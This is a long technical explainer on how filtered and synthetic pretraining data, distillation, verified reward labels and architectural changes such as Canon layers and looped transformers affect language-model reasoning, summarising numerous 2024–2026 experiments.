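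The choice of corpus made a large difference in an experiment by Su and colleagues. They trained 8-billion-parameter transformers on a trillion tokens each, changing only the web text, which made up 73% of the mixture. The average score on ten tests was 60.1 with the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, 57.0 with DCLM and 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu. But more than half of the lead over DCLM came from two tests, one of commonsense and one of general knowledge, and several other scores hardly changed.

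Strict filtering also leaves much less text to train on. DCLM and FineWeb-Edu discard about 90% of the pages, and most of what they keep is near-duplicates, so they contain only about 1 trillion and 0.2 trillion distinct tokens, respectively. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens. A run that long would go through DCLM's distinct text about 15 times, and the benefit of repetition falls after about four passes. The full Nemotron-CC has 4.4 trillion distinct tokens of web text, so the same run would take 3.4 passes.

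Su and colleagues trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC. It averaged 64.7 across ten tests, compared with 64.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 5 points higher on general knowledge but lower on six of the tests. Better filtering will probably bring further gains, but developers can get the gain from replacing unfiltered text with well-filtered text only once.

### Rephrasing it

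A model can turn one page into several training documents. Su and colleagues cut pages into segments and had a 12-billion-parameter model rewrite them. It put low-quality pages into the style of Wikipedia and turned high-quality ones into question-and-answer pairs, summaries or lists of facts, producing 1.9 trillion tokens in total. The facts were meant to come from the original pages, but Su and colleagues did not check whether the rewrites preserved them.

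Rewriting the poor pages raised the average score from 52.5 to 54.0. For the good pages, training on four passes through the originals plus rewritten versions, instead of eight passes through the originals, raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7. Both gains are smaller than the differences between the filtered corpora.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) examined what makes rephrasing work. The researchers trained models with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens each, usually half rewritten and half original, and averaged their scores on twelve tests. Training on DCLM, the best ordinary corpus they tried, gave an average of 13.8.

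| What varied | Average scores |
|---|---|
| Format of the rewritten text | Mathematics problems 15.3, tables 14.8, textbook-style passages 11.8 |
| Size of the rewriting model | 270 million weights 13.8, 1 billion 15.3, 27 billion 14.8 |
| Original text in the mixture | Tutorials alone 12.3, tutorials with web text 14.3 |
| Source of the text | Good pages only 11.8, half of them replaced by rewritten poor pages 13.0 |

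Runs with different random seeds varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points, so most of these differences are larger than the noise. The result for poor pages is encouraging because it means rewriting can recover useful training text from pages that a filter would discard.

Niklaus and colleagues found almost no benefit from rephrasing text with a model larger than a billion weights, even when the model being trained had 6.2 billion. That is not encouraging for the cycle Su and colleagues had hoped for, in which better models write better data, which then trains better models. One demanding prompt, which had the model plan before rewriting, did work better with a model of 4 billion weights. But if the gain from rephrasing came from the rewriting model's knowledge, larger models should have helped more. It seems to come from the format instead, so it won't grow automatically as models improve.

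Part of the gain may also depend on the choice of tests. Rewriting pages as tables with questions raised the score on one reading-comprehension test by 18.7 points, which adds 1.6 points to the twelve-test average. Scores on two tests of everyday common sense fell below DCLM's. Niklaus and colleagues themselves warn against mistaking text that merely resembles the tests for better training text.

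### Worked solutions and distillation

To make worked solutions, a developer takes problems with known answers, has a model write several solutions to each, discards those with wrong answers and trains on the rest. As in reinforcement learning, the information comes from the answer key, and the model can't learn from a problem it never solves.

Distillation removes this limit by having a stronger model write the solutions. Besides correct steps, the student model picks up the teacher's formatting, its way of expressing uncertainty and its habits about when to stop, according to *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 150 public studies and reports. Some traits reach the student even when the developer has removed every visible sign of them from the text.

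Distillation alone can't improve the best models, but a developer can use RL to improve one model and then train the next base model on the improved model's solutions. The new information comes from the checks used in RL, and distillation passes it to the next model.

Researchers disagree about how many solutions a model needs. Li and colleagues report that in two projects, LIMO and s1, a few hundred or a few thousand examples were enough to bring out strong reasoning. Other projects, such as OpenThoughts and Big-Math, gained from large and varied collections. According to their survey, a small set works when the starting model can already do most of what the examples demonstrate, while a large one helps when useful examples are rare or have to serve several models and subjects.

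Difficulty also depends on the model, so a collection of "hard" problems isn't useful for every model. Li and colleagues think data often matters more than the training algorithm, but they compared published reports without rerunning any experiments, and say their survey can't rank causes.

Controlled comparisons suggest that careful selection can partly make up for having fewer training examples, but that selecting by quality ratings alone may remove whole skills. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same models on two public collections of about a million examples each, and then on examples selected from both. In a trial with about 80,000 examples chosen only by quality ratings, the resulting model did well on commonsense reasoning but poorly on programming. Their final mixture, which also balanced the types of task, matched or beat both original collections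 on key tests with 14% fewer examples than the smaller one.

### Problems that models pose themselves

If a model could both write and solve its own problems, the supply of training tasks would have no obvious limit. Li and colleagues describe several systems that attempt this. They conclude that self-play still requires curation, but the work shifts from the data to whatever determines whether an answer is right.

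In Absolute Zero, a Python interpreter is used to check the model's answers. For example, the model can write a short program and an input for it, then practise predicting the output. Running the program gives the correct answer, even though no person has seen the problem. That answer is new information in the strict sense, because the model might have predicted something else.

Other systems train without an outside check. In TTRL, the model answers a question many times and training rewards the most common answer. Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its most frequent wrong answer 25% of the time. The vote will nearly always pick the right answer, and training makes it more common. On a harder question, the right answer might appear 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35%. Training then reinforces the mistake. Voting can make a model more consistent,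 but it can't detect when the most common answer is wrong.

Li and colleagues report this weakness in practice. In R-Zero, one copy of a model invents problems for another. Such systems label their own problems, and the labels can become less accurate as the problems get harder. Self-play is therefore most promising in programming and formal proof, where a checker stays reliable at any level of difficulty.

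Even with a perfect checker, training still needs a way to select problems that are hard for the model and related to skills people want. A program can produce endless multiplications of 40-digit numbers and check every one, but practising them would teach a model little about writing proofs.

### When the answer key is wrong

The clearest recent evidence about checks comes from text-to-SQL, the task of turning an English question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. RL usually rewards the model's query if it returns the same result as a reference query on an example database. Zhu and Choi (2026) found that this reward was often wrong in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*.

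Researchers drew about 2,500 problems from the training set of BIRD, a widely used benchmark, and had database experts correct them in up to four rounds. The experts found errors in 61% of the problems, and 52% of the reference queries were wrong. One question was about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but its reference query selected those with more than 10.

RL trains the model to repeat such errors. If seven answers in a group of eight are right and the eighth repeats the mistake in the reference query, the formula given earlier for DeepSeek's algorithm gives the wrong answer an advantage of +2.65 and each right answer −0.38.

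Zhu and Choi trained Kimi-K2.6, an open model, on each version of the data and tested it on two expert-corrected sets of questions. Training on the verified problems raised its accuracy by 5.0 and 7.2 percentage points, while training on the original set, which is 3.8 times as large, lowered it by 5.0 and 7.0 points. The model had learned to copy the errors in the larger set. *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds that changes to the training algorithm could not make up for wrong labels.

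Correcting the reference queries did not fix every reward, because a wrong query can return the right result by coincidence. If every order in the example database contains a single item, the average price per item equals the average price per order. Zhu and Choi used a program that tests whether two queries would agree on other databases, and it rejected 32.8% of the queries that had earned a reward, a share that did not fall during training. They then reduced the reward for such queries from 1 to 0.8 and penalised the model for skipping the background notes supplied with a question. Accuracy rose by another 2.8 to 3.8 points, removing between a quarter and two fifths of the remaining errors.

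The final model scored 93.8% on the fully corrected questions. On the set that kept unclear wording, it scored 93.0% by taking the most common result of 16 attempts. The human score of 92.96% comes from a related test, so "human level" is approximate. With 16 attempts per question, the model was also more accurate than two leading general models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, at 12–15% of their cost.

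Another model trained on the verified problems scored 12 to 14 points higher on two harder sets of database questions outside BIRD than the same model trained on the original data. These results cover only one kind of task, with particularly badly labelled data, so cleaner data may bring smaller gains elsewhere.

The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) suggests that verifying data may now help more than adding "architectural complexity". Architecture here means the chain of prompts and model calls that developers build around a language model. All the versions of Kimi-K2.6 in the experiment had the same network, so the result supports investing in data but doesn't show what a new network could do.

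Verification is expensive because it still needs people. Before the experts began, an automatic reviewer based on OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, had looked for errors. About 91% of its reports were correct, but it found only a quarter of the errors. Newer models may find more. Until they do, expert time limits how much can be checked well, as Barber and Denain also found in the market for RL environments.

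### Model collapse and the reply to it

A common objection to synthetic data is that models will get worse if they learn from one another. In the best-known demonstration, published in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on the output of the one before. Rare kinds of text disappeared first, and later the output lost most of its variety. The researchers called this model collapse.

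A bell curve is enough to show the mechanism. Draw n samples from a Gaussian distribution, fit a new Gaussian to them, draw n samples from the new one, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. That mean always lies a little closer to the samples than the true mean does, so the fit is slightly too narrow on average:

E[new variance] = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

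After t rounds, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)^t times the original. With n = 100 and 100 rounds, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant. But a typical run still ends with about 36% of the original variance, while a few runs with very large variances raise the average.

The result changes if the developer keeps the old data. Suppose each round adds n samples from the latest fit to a pool that still contains the real samples and all the earlier synthetic ones. In round t, the new samples are only one part in t of the pool, so they shift its mean t times less. The loss of variance depends on the square of that shift, and the factor for round t becomes

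1 − 1/(n t²)

The losses now shrink so fast that they total less than π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first round's loss. With n = 100, more than 98% of the variance remains no matter how many rounds follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression in 2024. The error grew with every round when synthetic data replaced the old data, but stayed below a fixed limit when synthetic data was added to the old data.

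A bounded error only means that synthetic data does little harm. For synthetic data to help, something has to select or correct it. Suppose a model solves a type of equation in 20% of its attempts. If it trains on all of them, its training data has the same mix of right and wrong answers that it already produces. If a checker first removes the wrong answers, every example is right, even though the model wrote them all.

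The 2026 experiments fit this account. Niklaus and colleagues varied the share of rewritten text from 10% to 90%, and every mixture beat the best ordinary corpus, with the highest scores between 60% and 80%. Using only rewritten pages usually gave worse results than using a mixture. However, they trained only one generation of models, on rewritten human pages, so they did not test what happens over many generations.

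They also found a milder loss of variety. When asked to turn pages into mathematics problems, the model Qwen 3 followed the instructions more faithfully than the similarly sized SmolLM2, but 7,619 of 10,000 outputs began with the same word. SmolLM2's outputs were messier and more varied, and models trained on them scored higher. A developer who selects only for correct form can therefore make the data worse.

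Synthetic text also enters corpora without anyone planning it. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) cites estimates that 74% of newly published web pages contain some AI-generated material and that 30–40% of the text on the active web is synthetic. These estimates depend on imperfect detectors, and the first includes pages that a model wrote only in part. Developers can still use older pages. Nemotron-CC, for example, draws on archives going back to 2013. New human text is harder to find, because scraped pages don't come with labels showing whether a person wrote them.

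### How much human text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to have used all of it between 2026 and 2032. This June 2024 estimate remains Epoch AI's main one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a far smaller figure, about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. The gap is mostly due to different definitions. Epoch's 2022 estimate was also about 10 trillion. Epoch raised it fivefold after experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can be as good as books and papers, and by another factor of 2 to 5 because developers can train a model on the same text several times.

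Demand has grown quickly too. According to Epoch AI, language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year. At that rate, a dataset the size of Llama 3.1's in mid-2024, 15 trillion tokens, would grow to 300 trillion in late 2026. Many leading developers don't disclose the size of their corpora, so outsiders can't tell whether the trend has held.

Reaching the limit on available text would not stop progress at once. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that developers could keep the text fixed and enlarge the model, which would be equivalent to using up to about 100 times more compute before the gains levelled off. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that training runs in 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025. If developers divided the increase equally between model size and text, they would need about 32 times as much text. Epoch expects synthetic data, images and video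 to fill the gap.

There is better reason to expect synthetic data to keep improving reasoning than general knowledge. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and programming. Programs can check the answers in those areas, but no similar check exists for most facts about the world, and a model can't deduce what happened in a town if its training data doesn't cover those events.

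The same concern divides people who expect AI research to speed up sharply. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that gathering the necessary data would make the speed-up take significantly longer than in forecasts that put it at less than a year. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* replies that AI researchers could first invent an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does. The reply may be right, but it relies on a new way of learning, so it doesn't support the view that present methods need only more and better data.

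### When to introduce reasoning examples

Developers usually add most worked solutions in the last part of pretraining or in post-training. In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu recommends starting much earlier. He trained models with up to 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, then gave them a very simple two-step question. The prompt listed three people's birth years and said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group.

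Almost no model reliably beat the 33% accuracy expected from guessing among the three years. The largest transformers reached about 50% when the prompt contained only the task, but they lost most of that advantage when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. These models had learned many facts from a trillion tokens of carefully selected and rewritten web text, but they had not learned to combine two statements from the prompt.

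Allen-Zhu concludes that such examples should appear well before the trillionth token, so that the network learns to reason while it is still acquiring knowledge. This is plausible, because RL can't reinforce a skill that the model lacks after pretraining. But these runs did not compare early with late examples, so they show that ordinary web text is not enough but not that early placement is better. The chess experiment described earlier doesn't settle this either, because Shen and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining text, not when reasoning examples appeared.

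Early examples also have a drawback, since every token of worked solutions replaces other text. In the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, structured material improved reading comprehension but weakened everyday common sense, and the best mixtures kept a substantial share of ordinary web pages.

The stage at which a model trains on worked solutions also affects whether researchers credit its gains to data or to RL. If the pretraining corpus contains many worked solutions, the base model already writes chains of thought before RL begins. A skill that RL would otherwise have developed then counts as a gain from better data, even if the solutions came from an earlier model that learned to write them through RL.

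## What do controlled tests say a new architecture can add to reasoning?

RL and better data don't change how many sequential steps a transformer can take before it produces a token. A 32-layer network runs its layers one after another, however hard the question is. Each layer processes all the prompt's tokens at once, so a longer prompt adds parallel work but no sequential steps. Some problems need more sequential steps as they get bigger, and to solve them a model must either write a chain of thought or have more depth.

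### The fixed-depth argument

Suppose a prompt lists one-way flights and asks whether a traveller can get from Lisbon to Osaka. A transformer has the same number of layers to find the route whether it takes two flights or fifty. Computer scientists call this problem directed graph connectivity. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, the class of problems that a circuit of fixed depth and moderate size can solve if its gates can count how many of their inputs are on. If a widely held conjecture is true, the flight problem lies outside TC⁰, and no transformer that answers without a chain of thought can be right for lists of every length, however well it is trained.

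A chain of thought loosens this limit, because each token the model writes can carry an intermediate result into the next run of the network. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps for an input of n tokens:

| Length of the chain | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, and still not the flight problem |
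| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, such as tracking whose turn it is in a game |
| About n² | The flight problem |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

In the proofs, the transformer imitates a simple computer and writes one token for each step of the computation, so the chains can become very long. If a computation takes n² steps for a list of n tokens, a list of 1,000 tokens requires a chain of a million.

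More depth can solve the problem in far fewer steps. One round of layers can find every pair of cities connected by at most two flights. The next round joins those connections end to end to cover up to four flights, and the one after that covers eight. Seven rounds are enough for 128 flights. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a looped transformer can solve connectivity and track the state of a finite-state machine if it repeats its middle layers about log n times. Making the network wider is a poor substitute, because the width would have to grow faster than any power of n.

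But the same theorem weakens the simplest argument for looping. A transformer that loops a fixed number of times is a special case of an ordinary transformer with the same total depth, so the theorem supports adding depth, not reusing weights. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for graphs with up to 128 points and 80 layers for graphs with up to 2.1 billion, with every two extra layers doubling the limit. A large ordinary transformer is therefore deep enough, in principle, for any flight list that anyone would give it. For state tracking, 32 layers are enough for sequences of only 107 symbols, while 80 are enough for 440,000.

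The proofs rely on hand-chosen weights and an idealised form of attention, so they show that suitable weights exist but not that training would find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) shows that training can find a general method for connectivity, but only with the right data, and it cites experiments in which transformers had more trouble as the graphs grew. The limits seem to matter in practice for at least one kind of task. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track states, the depth the models needed grew with the logarithm of the input length, close to what their theory predicts. But they trained directly on that task, whereas a language model has to pick up such skills from general text.

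The two-hop question from the previous section shows that what a network learns can fall far short of what its architecture makes possible. Even the largest transformers in *Physics of Language Models* got only about half of these questions right. Depth wasn't the obstacle, because their 32 layers are far more than a network needs to look up who shares a birth year with whom and then look up the year.

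### A small change measured at scale

*Physics of Language Models* is also the largest controlled comparison of architectures considered here. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, at sizes of 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on 1 to 2 trillion tokens from the same corpus, Nemotron-CC. One 8-billion-parameter run cost about $100,000. He tuned the learning rate for every design, because a new design often seems better only because researchers tuned the old one poorly.

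The change he tested on transformers is the Canon layer. Normally a token can get information from its neighbours only through attention, which searches the whole text even when the token just needs the word before it. A Canon layer adds a direct connection. If h_t is the list of numbers for token t, the layer replaces it with

h_t + w₀h_t + w₁h_(t−1) + w₂h_(t−2) + w₃h_(t−3)

where training sets the weights w separately for each position in the list. Canon layers at four places in every block add at most 0.15% to the number of parameters and 2–3% to the time for a training step.

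Canon layers improved the average score over 13 standard tests by 0.8 to 1.5 points, with a gain of 0.8 points at 8 billion parameters. In all four settings, even the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them, so luck is an unlikely explanation. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the 8-billion-parameter model with Canon layers reached the ordinary model's final score with about 28% fewer training tokens. That is a compute-equivalent gain of 1/0.72, or roughly 1.4. The saving did not appear to shrink between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters. The Canon models also used a reduced form of position encoding, so the saving comes from the combination rather than from Canon layers alone.

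Switching the corpus from FineWeb-Edu to Nemotron-CC added 7 points in the comparison described earlier. At the same size and budget, Canon layers add about a ninth as much, although the two averages cover slightly different tests. Careful tuning also seems to matter more than Canon layers, since Allen-Zhu's ordinary transformer scored 2.5 points above NVIDIA's with the same size, data and budget. But a developer who already uses the best available corpus can't gain those 7 points again, whereas Canon layers raised scores even with that corpus.

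These runs are also a reason to distrust small experiments that find little benefit from architecture. In an earlier study with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gain from Canon layers was smaller than the variation between random seeds. That study used about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per run, some 80 times the most compute used in Patel and Han's comparison of recipes and corpora, so their experiment would probably have missed an improvement of this kind. Allen-Zhu can't tell whether the gain became visible because of the extra tokens or the better corpus.

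### What standard tests miss

The test average also hides differences that matter for reasoning. Allen-Zhu compared transformers with three kinds of linear model, which replace attention with a running memory of fixed size: Mamba2, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet. With Canon layers added, two of the three beat the best transformer on the 13 standard tests at every size, by up to 0.8 points. Those tests mostly measure knowledge and common sense, which a model stores in its weights.

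He then gave the models five sentences, each stating one person's birth year, mixed into varying amounts of unrelated Wikipedia text, and asked for one of the years. Without the extra text, every model scored at least 99%. With 500 tokens of extra text, about a page, the transformers still scored at least 99.5%, while the linear models scored 95–98% at 8 billion parameters and as low as 72.5% at 1.3 billion. With 2,000 tokens, the best of the largest linear models scored 68%, compared with more than 97% for the transformers.

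Five birth years take up far too little space to fill the linear models' memory. The models learn to retrieve such facts more slowly, and Allen-Zhu acknowledges that much longer training might close the gap. The usual retrieval test doesn't detect the problem because the sentence hidden in the text is so odd that any model will remember it. A model working through a long problem has to find ordinary facts and its own earlier results, which don't stand out. This may be why MiniMax saw poor reasoning after switching to linear attention, and why designs such as Qwen3-Next keep full attention in some layers.

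Canon layers raised the 1.3-billion-parameter transformer's retrieval score from 40% to 93% when the test included 4,000 tokens of extra text, but raised its standard average by only about 1 point. Comparing models only on standard averages would therefore miss the retrieval gain.

Exploratory hybrids of attention and linear layers didn't solve the two-hop questions reliably either. When every design scores near chance, the test can't show which would learn the skill fastest from suitable examples. Small synthetic experiments suggest they would differ. On a task that requires following several links, a transformer with Canon layers quickly reached near-perfect accuracy, while linear models trained on the same data had difficulty reaching 99% even with only one or two links. The right training data probably matters most for this skill, and the architecture affects how much a model learns from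 it.

### What a loop is worth at equal compute

Recurrent depth is a larger change, and the main difficulty is choosing a fair comparison. Every loop uses computation, so a looped model that beats an ordinary model with the same number of parameters may do so only because it uses more computation.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, controlled for this by giving every model 20 layer runs per token. The first two and last two layers always ran once. The 16 runs in the middle came from 16 different layers, or from 8 layers run twice, 4 run four times or 2 run eight times. After 116 training runs at budgets from about 5 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, they fitted a scaling law in which the usual number of parameters is replaced by an effective number:

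N_eff = N_once + r^φ · N_rec

N_once is the number of parameters used once per token, N_rec is the number in the loop, and r is the number of loops. The exponent φ measures how useful repetition is. If φ were 1, a looped block would be worth as much as r different blocks, and if φ were 0, running it again would add nothing. The best fit for φ was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

Schwethelm and colleagues give the example of a model with 410 million parameters and four loops. About half of its parameters are in the loop, and 4^0.46 is 1.89, so the formula gives roughly 205 + 1.89 × 205, or 590 million effective parameters. They put the figure at 580 million. Training compute depends on the actual number of uses, 205 + 4 × 205, so it is about the same as for an ordinary model with a billion parameters. The looped model performs only like a 580M model, though storing it takes only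 as much memory as a 410M model.

The disadvantage didn't disappear with scale. At the best model size for each budget, four loops raised the loss by 0.05 to 0.08. In a run with about 20 times the largest original budget, they raised it by 0.061.

φ depended on how the loop was built and trained. Hyperconnections, which carry two parallel versions of the internal state from one loop to the next and mix them, raised φ to 0.65. Models with two loops then matched or beat the ordinary model at some budgets, although the ordinary model had no hyperconnections. A common training shortcut, which computes weight updates from only the last few loops, lowered φ to 0.38. The shortcut also lowered the loss because it left compute for more training tokens, so someone looking only at the loss would have wrongly concluded that it made the loops work better.

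### More arithmetic in the same time

One result points the other way. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (July 2026) trained Loopie, a looped mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active for each token. They compared it with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters and 3 billion active, built like Alibaba's Qwen3 and trained for the same length of time. Loopie was worse at first but overtook the larger model after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead until the comparison ended at 800 billion. Looped models also did better at four smaller sizes.

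Gao and colleagues matched the two models on training time, not on arithmetic. By their estimate Loopie does 1.42 times as much arithmetic per token. The ordinary model has 48 layers of width 2,048, while Loopie has 27 layers of width 2,304 and runs each of them twice. The work in a layer grows with the square of its width, so the ratio is

(27 × 2 × 2,304²) / (48 × 2,048²) = 1.42

Loopie can do this in the same time because it has fewer layers to store. During training, a chip has to keep intermediate results for every stored layer until it has computed the weight updates. With about half as many stored layers, the chips had room to process twice as many sequences at once and spent less time idle. Gao and colleagues used the saved time to make the model bigger.

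So Loopie doesn't contradict Schwethelm and colleagues. Compute-equivalent gain, as defined in earlier sections, counts FLOP, and Loopie shows no gain by that measure because nobody tested an ordinary model with 42% more arithmetic. Developers pay for chip time, however, and the comparison is fair on that basis. The result may not carry over to every machine, since the advantage depends on how limited memory is, but Gao and colleagues searched for the fastest settings for both models and found similar savings on several kinds of chip. The saving applies only to training, because the finished model still does the extra arithmetic when it writes an answer.

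Loopie's benchmark results don't fit the scaling law. Under that law, two models that train on the same number of tokens keep the same difference in loss throughout, so a looped model that starts behind can't overtake the other. Loopie did overtake on benchmark scores. Its layer order had a similarly delayed effect, since repeating each layer immediately was slightly worse than repeating the whole stack until about 1.2 trillion tokens, and better afterwards. Schwethelm and colleagues' longest run used 47 billion tokens, so their law might change in much longer training. Another possibility is that benchmark scores don't follow the loss.

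The matched comparison provides little evidence about reasoning, because its eight tests mostly cover knowledge and common sense and include no mathematics. After further training on 2 trillion tokens of worked examples and then RL, Loopie scored 92.1% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 90.1% for Qwen's own reasoning model of the larger size. Those two models differ in data and post-training as well as architecture.

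### Does looping help reasoning more than it helps loss?

The idea is plausible. Facts take up space in the weights, and a loop adds no weights. Reasoning often means applying the same rule repeatedly, which a loop does naturally, whereas an ordinary network has to learn the rule separately in each layer where it might need it.

The best-known evidence is Ouro, a pair of open models from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, and run their whole stack of layers four times. The smaller one scored 82.4% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, compared with 59.6% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. It scored lower on MMLU, which relies more on knowledge (67.4% against 73.2%). However, the models were not matched in compute or training data. Running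 a 1.4-billion-parameter model four times takes about as much compute as running a 5.6-billion-parameter model once, and Ouro's training text included many questions with worked solutions.

Zhu and colleagues also ran small experiments that are better controlled. In one, they trained models with 1 to 40 million parameters to memorise invented biographies and measured how much each could store. With or without loops, the models held about 2 bits per parameter. In another, models had to evaluate an arithmetic expression modulo 23 and give the answer at once, without writing intermediate steps. The accuracy depended on how many operations the longest expressions contained:

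| Network | Layer runs | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, no loop | 3 | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 12 layers, no loop | 12 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |
| 6 layers, 2 loops | 12 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 3 layers, 4 loops | 12 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 2 layers, 6 loops | 12 | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |

The last four networks use the same amount of computation, and on the hardest expressions, three layers run four times clearly beat 12 different layers. This is the strongest evidence that reusing weights can itself help reasoning. However, the task suits a loop unusually well because it consists of applying a few rules many times.

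The results for language models are less clear. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared looped and ordinary models trained on the same text. One looped model stored 28 layers but ran the middle 12 eight times, for a total of 112 layer runs. The table compares it with two ordinary networks, one with 28 layers, which uses the same amount of memory, and one with 112, which does the same amount of computation. The last column, calculated from the scores, shows what share of the gap between the two ordinary networks looping closed.

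| Test | 28 layers | Looped | 112 layers | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 31.0 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29.1 | 60.7 | 64.2 | 90% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 39.9 | 48.5 | 54.9 | 58% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 12.8 | 27.4 | 47.6 | 42% |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 25.2 | 29.0 | 38.8 | 28% |

Looping made up for nearly all the missing layers when the model had to work out an answer from a passage or solve an easy problem, but did little to make up for them when it had to recall facts. This fits Ouro's result on memory. Competition mathematics was an exception, as the ordinary network with equal computation was still 20 points ahead.

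The looped design did better when Huang and colleagues used mixtures of experts. A looped model that stored 8 billion parameters scored 83.6% on GSM8K, against 80.8% for an ordinary model that stored 32 billion and did as much computation. The looped model also scored higher on DROP and tied on MATH500, but it scored lower on the other seven of the ten tests, including TriviaQA, where it was 8 points behind. Each model was trained once, so a 3-point lead may not appear again if the training is repeated. In the smaller models, looping only the middle layers instead of the whole stack raised the MATH500 score from 20.8% to 32.8% with no extra computation.

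Schwethelm and colleagues looked for the same effect and didn't find it. At equal compute, their looped models fell behind by less on reading comprehension and factual knowledge than on overall loss. On mathematical word problems and simple reasoning tasks, the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. They consider the question unresolved and suggest that training on text with more reasoning might reveal a difference.

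Based on these experiments, a loop probably helps a model work with information it already has more than it helps the model store facts. The experiments don't show that a looped language model reasons better overall than an ordinary one with the same compute.

### More loops for harder problems

The theorem about depth requires the number of loops to grow with the size of the problem. If a trained model could add loops for harder questions, it could spend more computation on them without writing anything. Current models mostly can't work well with more loops than they were trained with. The larger Ouro reasoning model, which was trained with four loops, scored 70% on the 2024 AIME with three loops and 65% with four, but only 39% with eight.

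Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, studied why extra loops can lower accuracy. In small networks trained on addition, they found that one common way of normalising the internal state let it grow with each loop until it no longer resembled anything the network had handled in training. Another way kept the state bounded, but it settled on values that gave wrong answers. They therefore trained models with a random number of loops and added a penalty when small changes in the state grew from one loop to the next, so that the state would settle. On GSM8K, the smaller Ouro model's accuracy fell 20.5% from its peak by the eighth loop, while the version trained this way had a higher peak and still fell, but by 8.3%.

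Looping can also complicate RL. Ouro varies the number of loops for each token, but the fast software used to generate answers for RL is designed for a fixed amount of computation. Zhu and colleagues tried to work around this, and also tried RL with exactly four loops, but neither version improved on the fine-tuned model. They suspect that such small models had little left to gain after millions of worked examples. Loopie always runs two loops, which avoids the software problem, and its developers trained it with RL on mathematics and then on code.

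Small puzzle-solving networks rely on recurrence much more heavily. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a fast module refines a tentative solution several times, then a slow module updates the overall plan and the fast one starts again. The Tiny Recursive Model uses the same weights for both roles. These networks do well on Sudoku, mazes and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, where a solver can keep improving an attempt and needs almost no knowledge of the world. Researchers disagree about how much the two-level structure contributes. One study that Huang and colleagues cite matched the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's performance on Sudoku using only the fast module.

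When Huang and colleagues gave a looped language model a fast and a slow state with shared weights, three of ten scores rose by more than a point and three fell by more than a point, including MATH500, which fell by 7.2. Success on puzzles is evidence that repeated refinement can be powerful for a narrow task, but this design didn't transfer to language.

### Cheaper designs and the cost of RL

Architecture can also improve reasoning indirectly, by reducing the compute needed for RL and long answers. The compute used per token limits how many attempts a developer can run during RL. Gao and colleagues note that a mixture of experts saves compute both in training and when the model answers.

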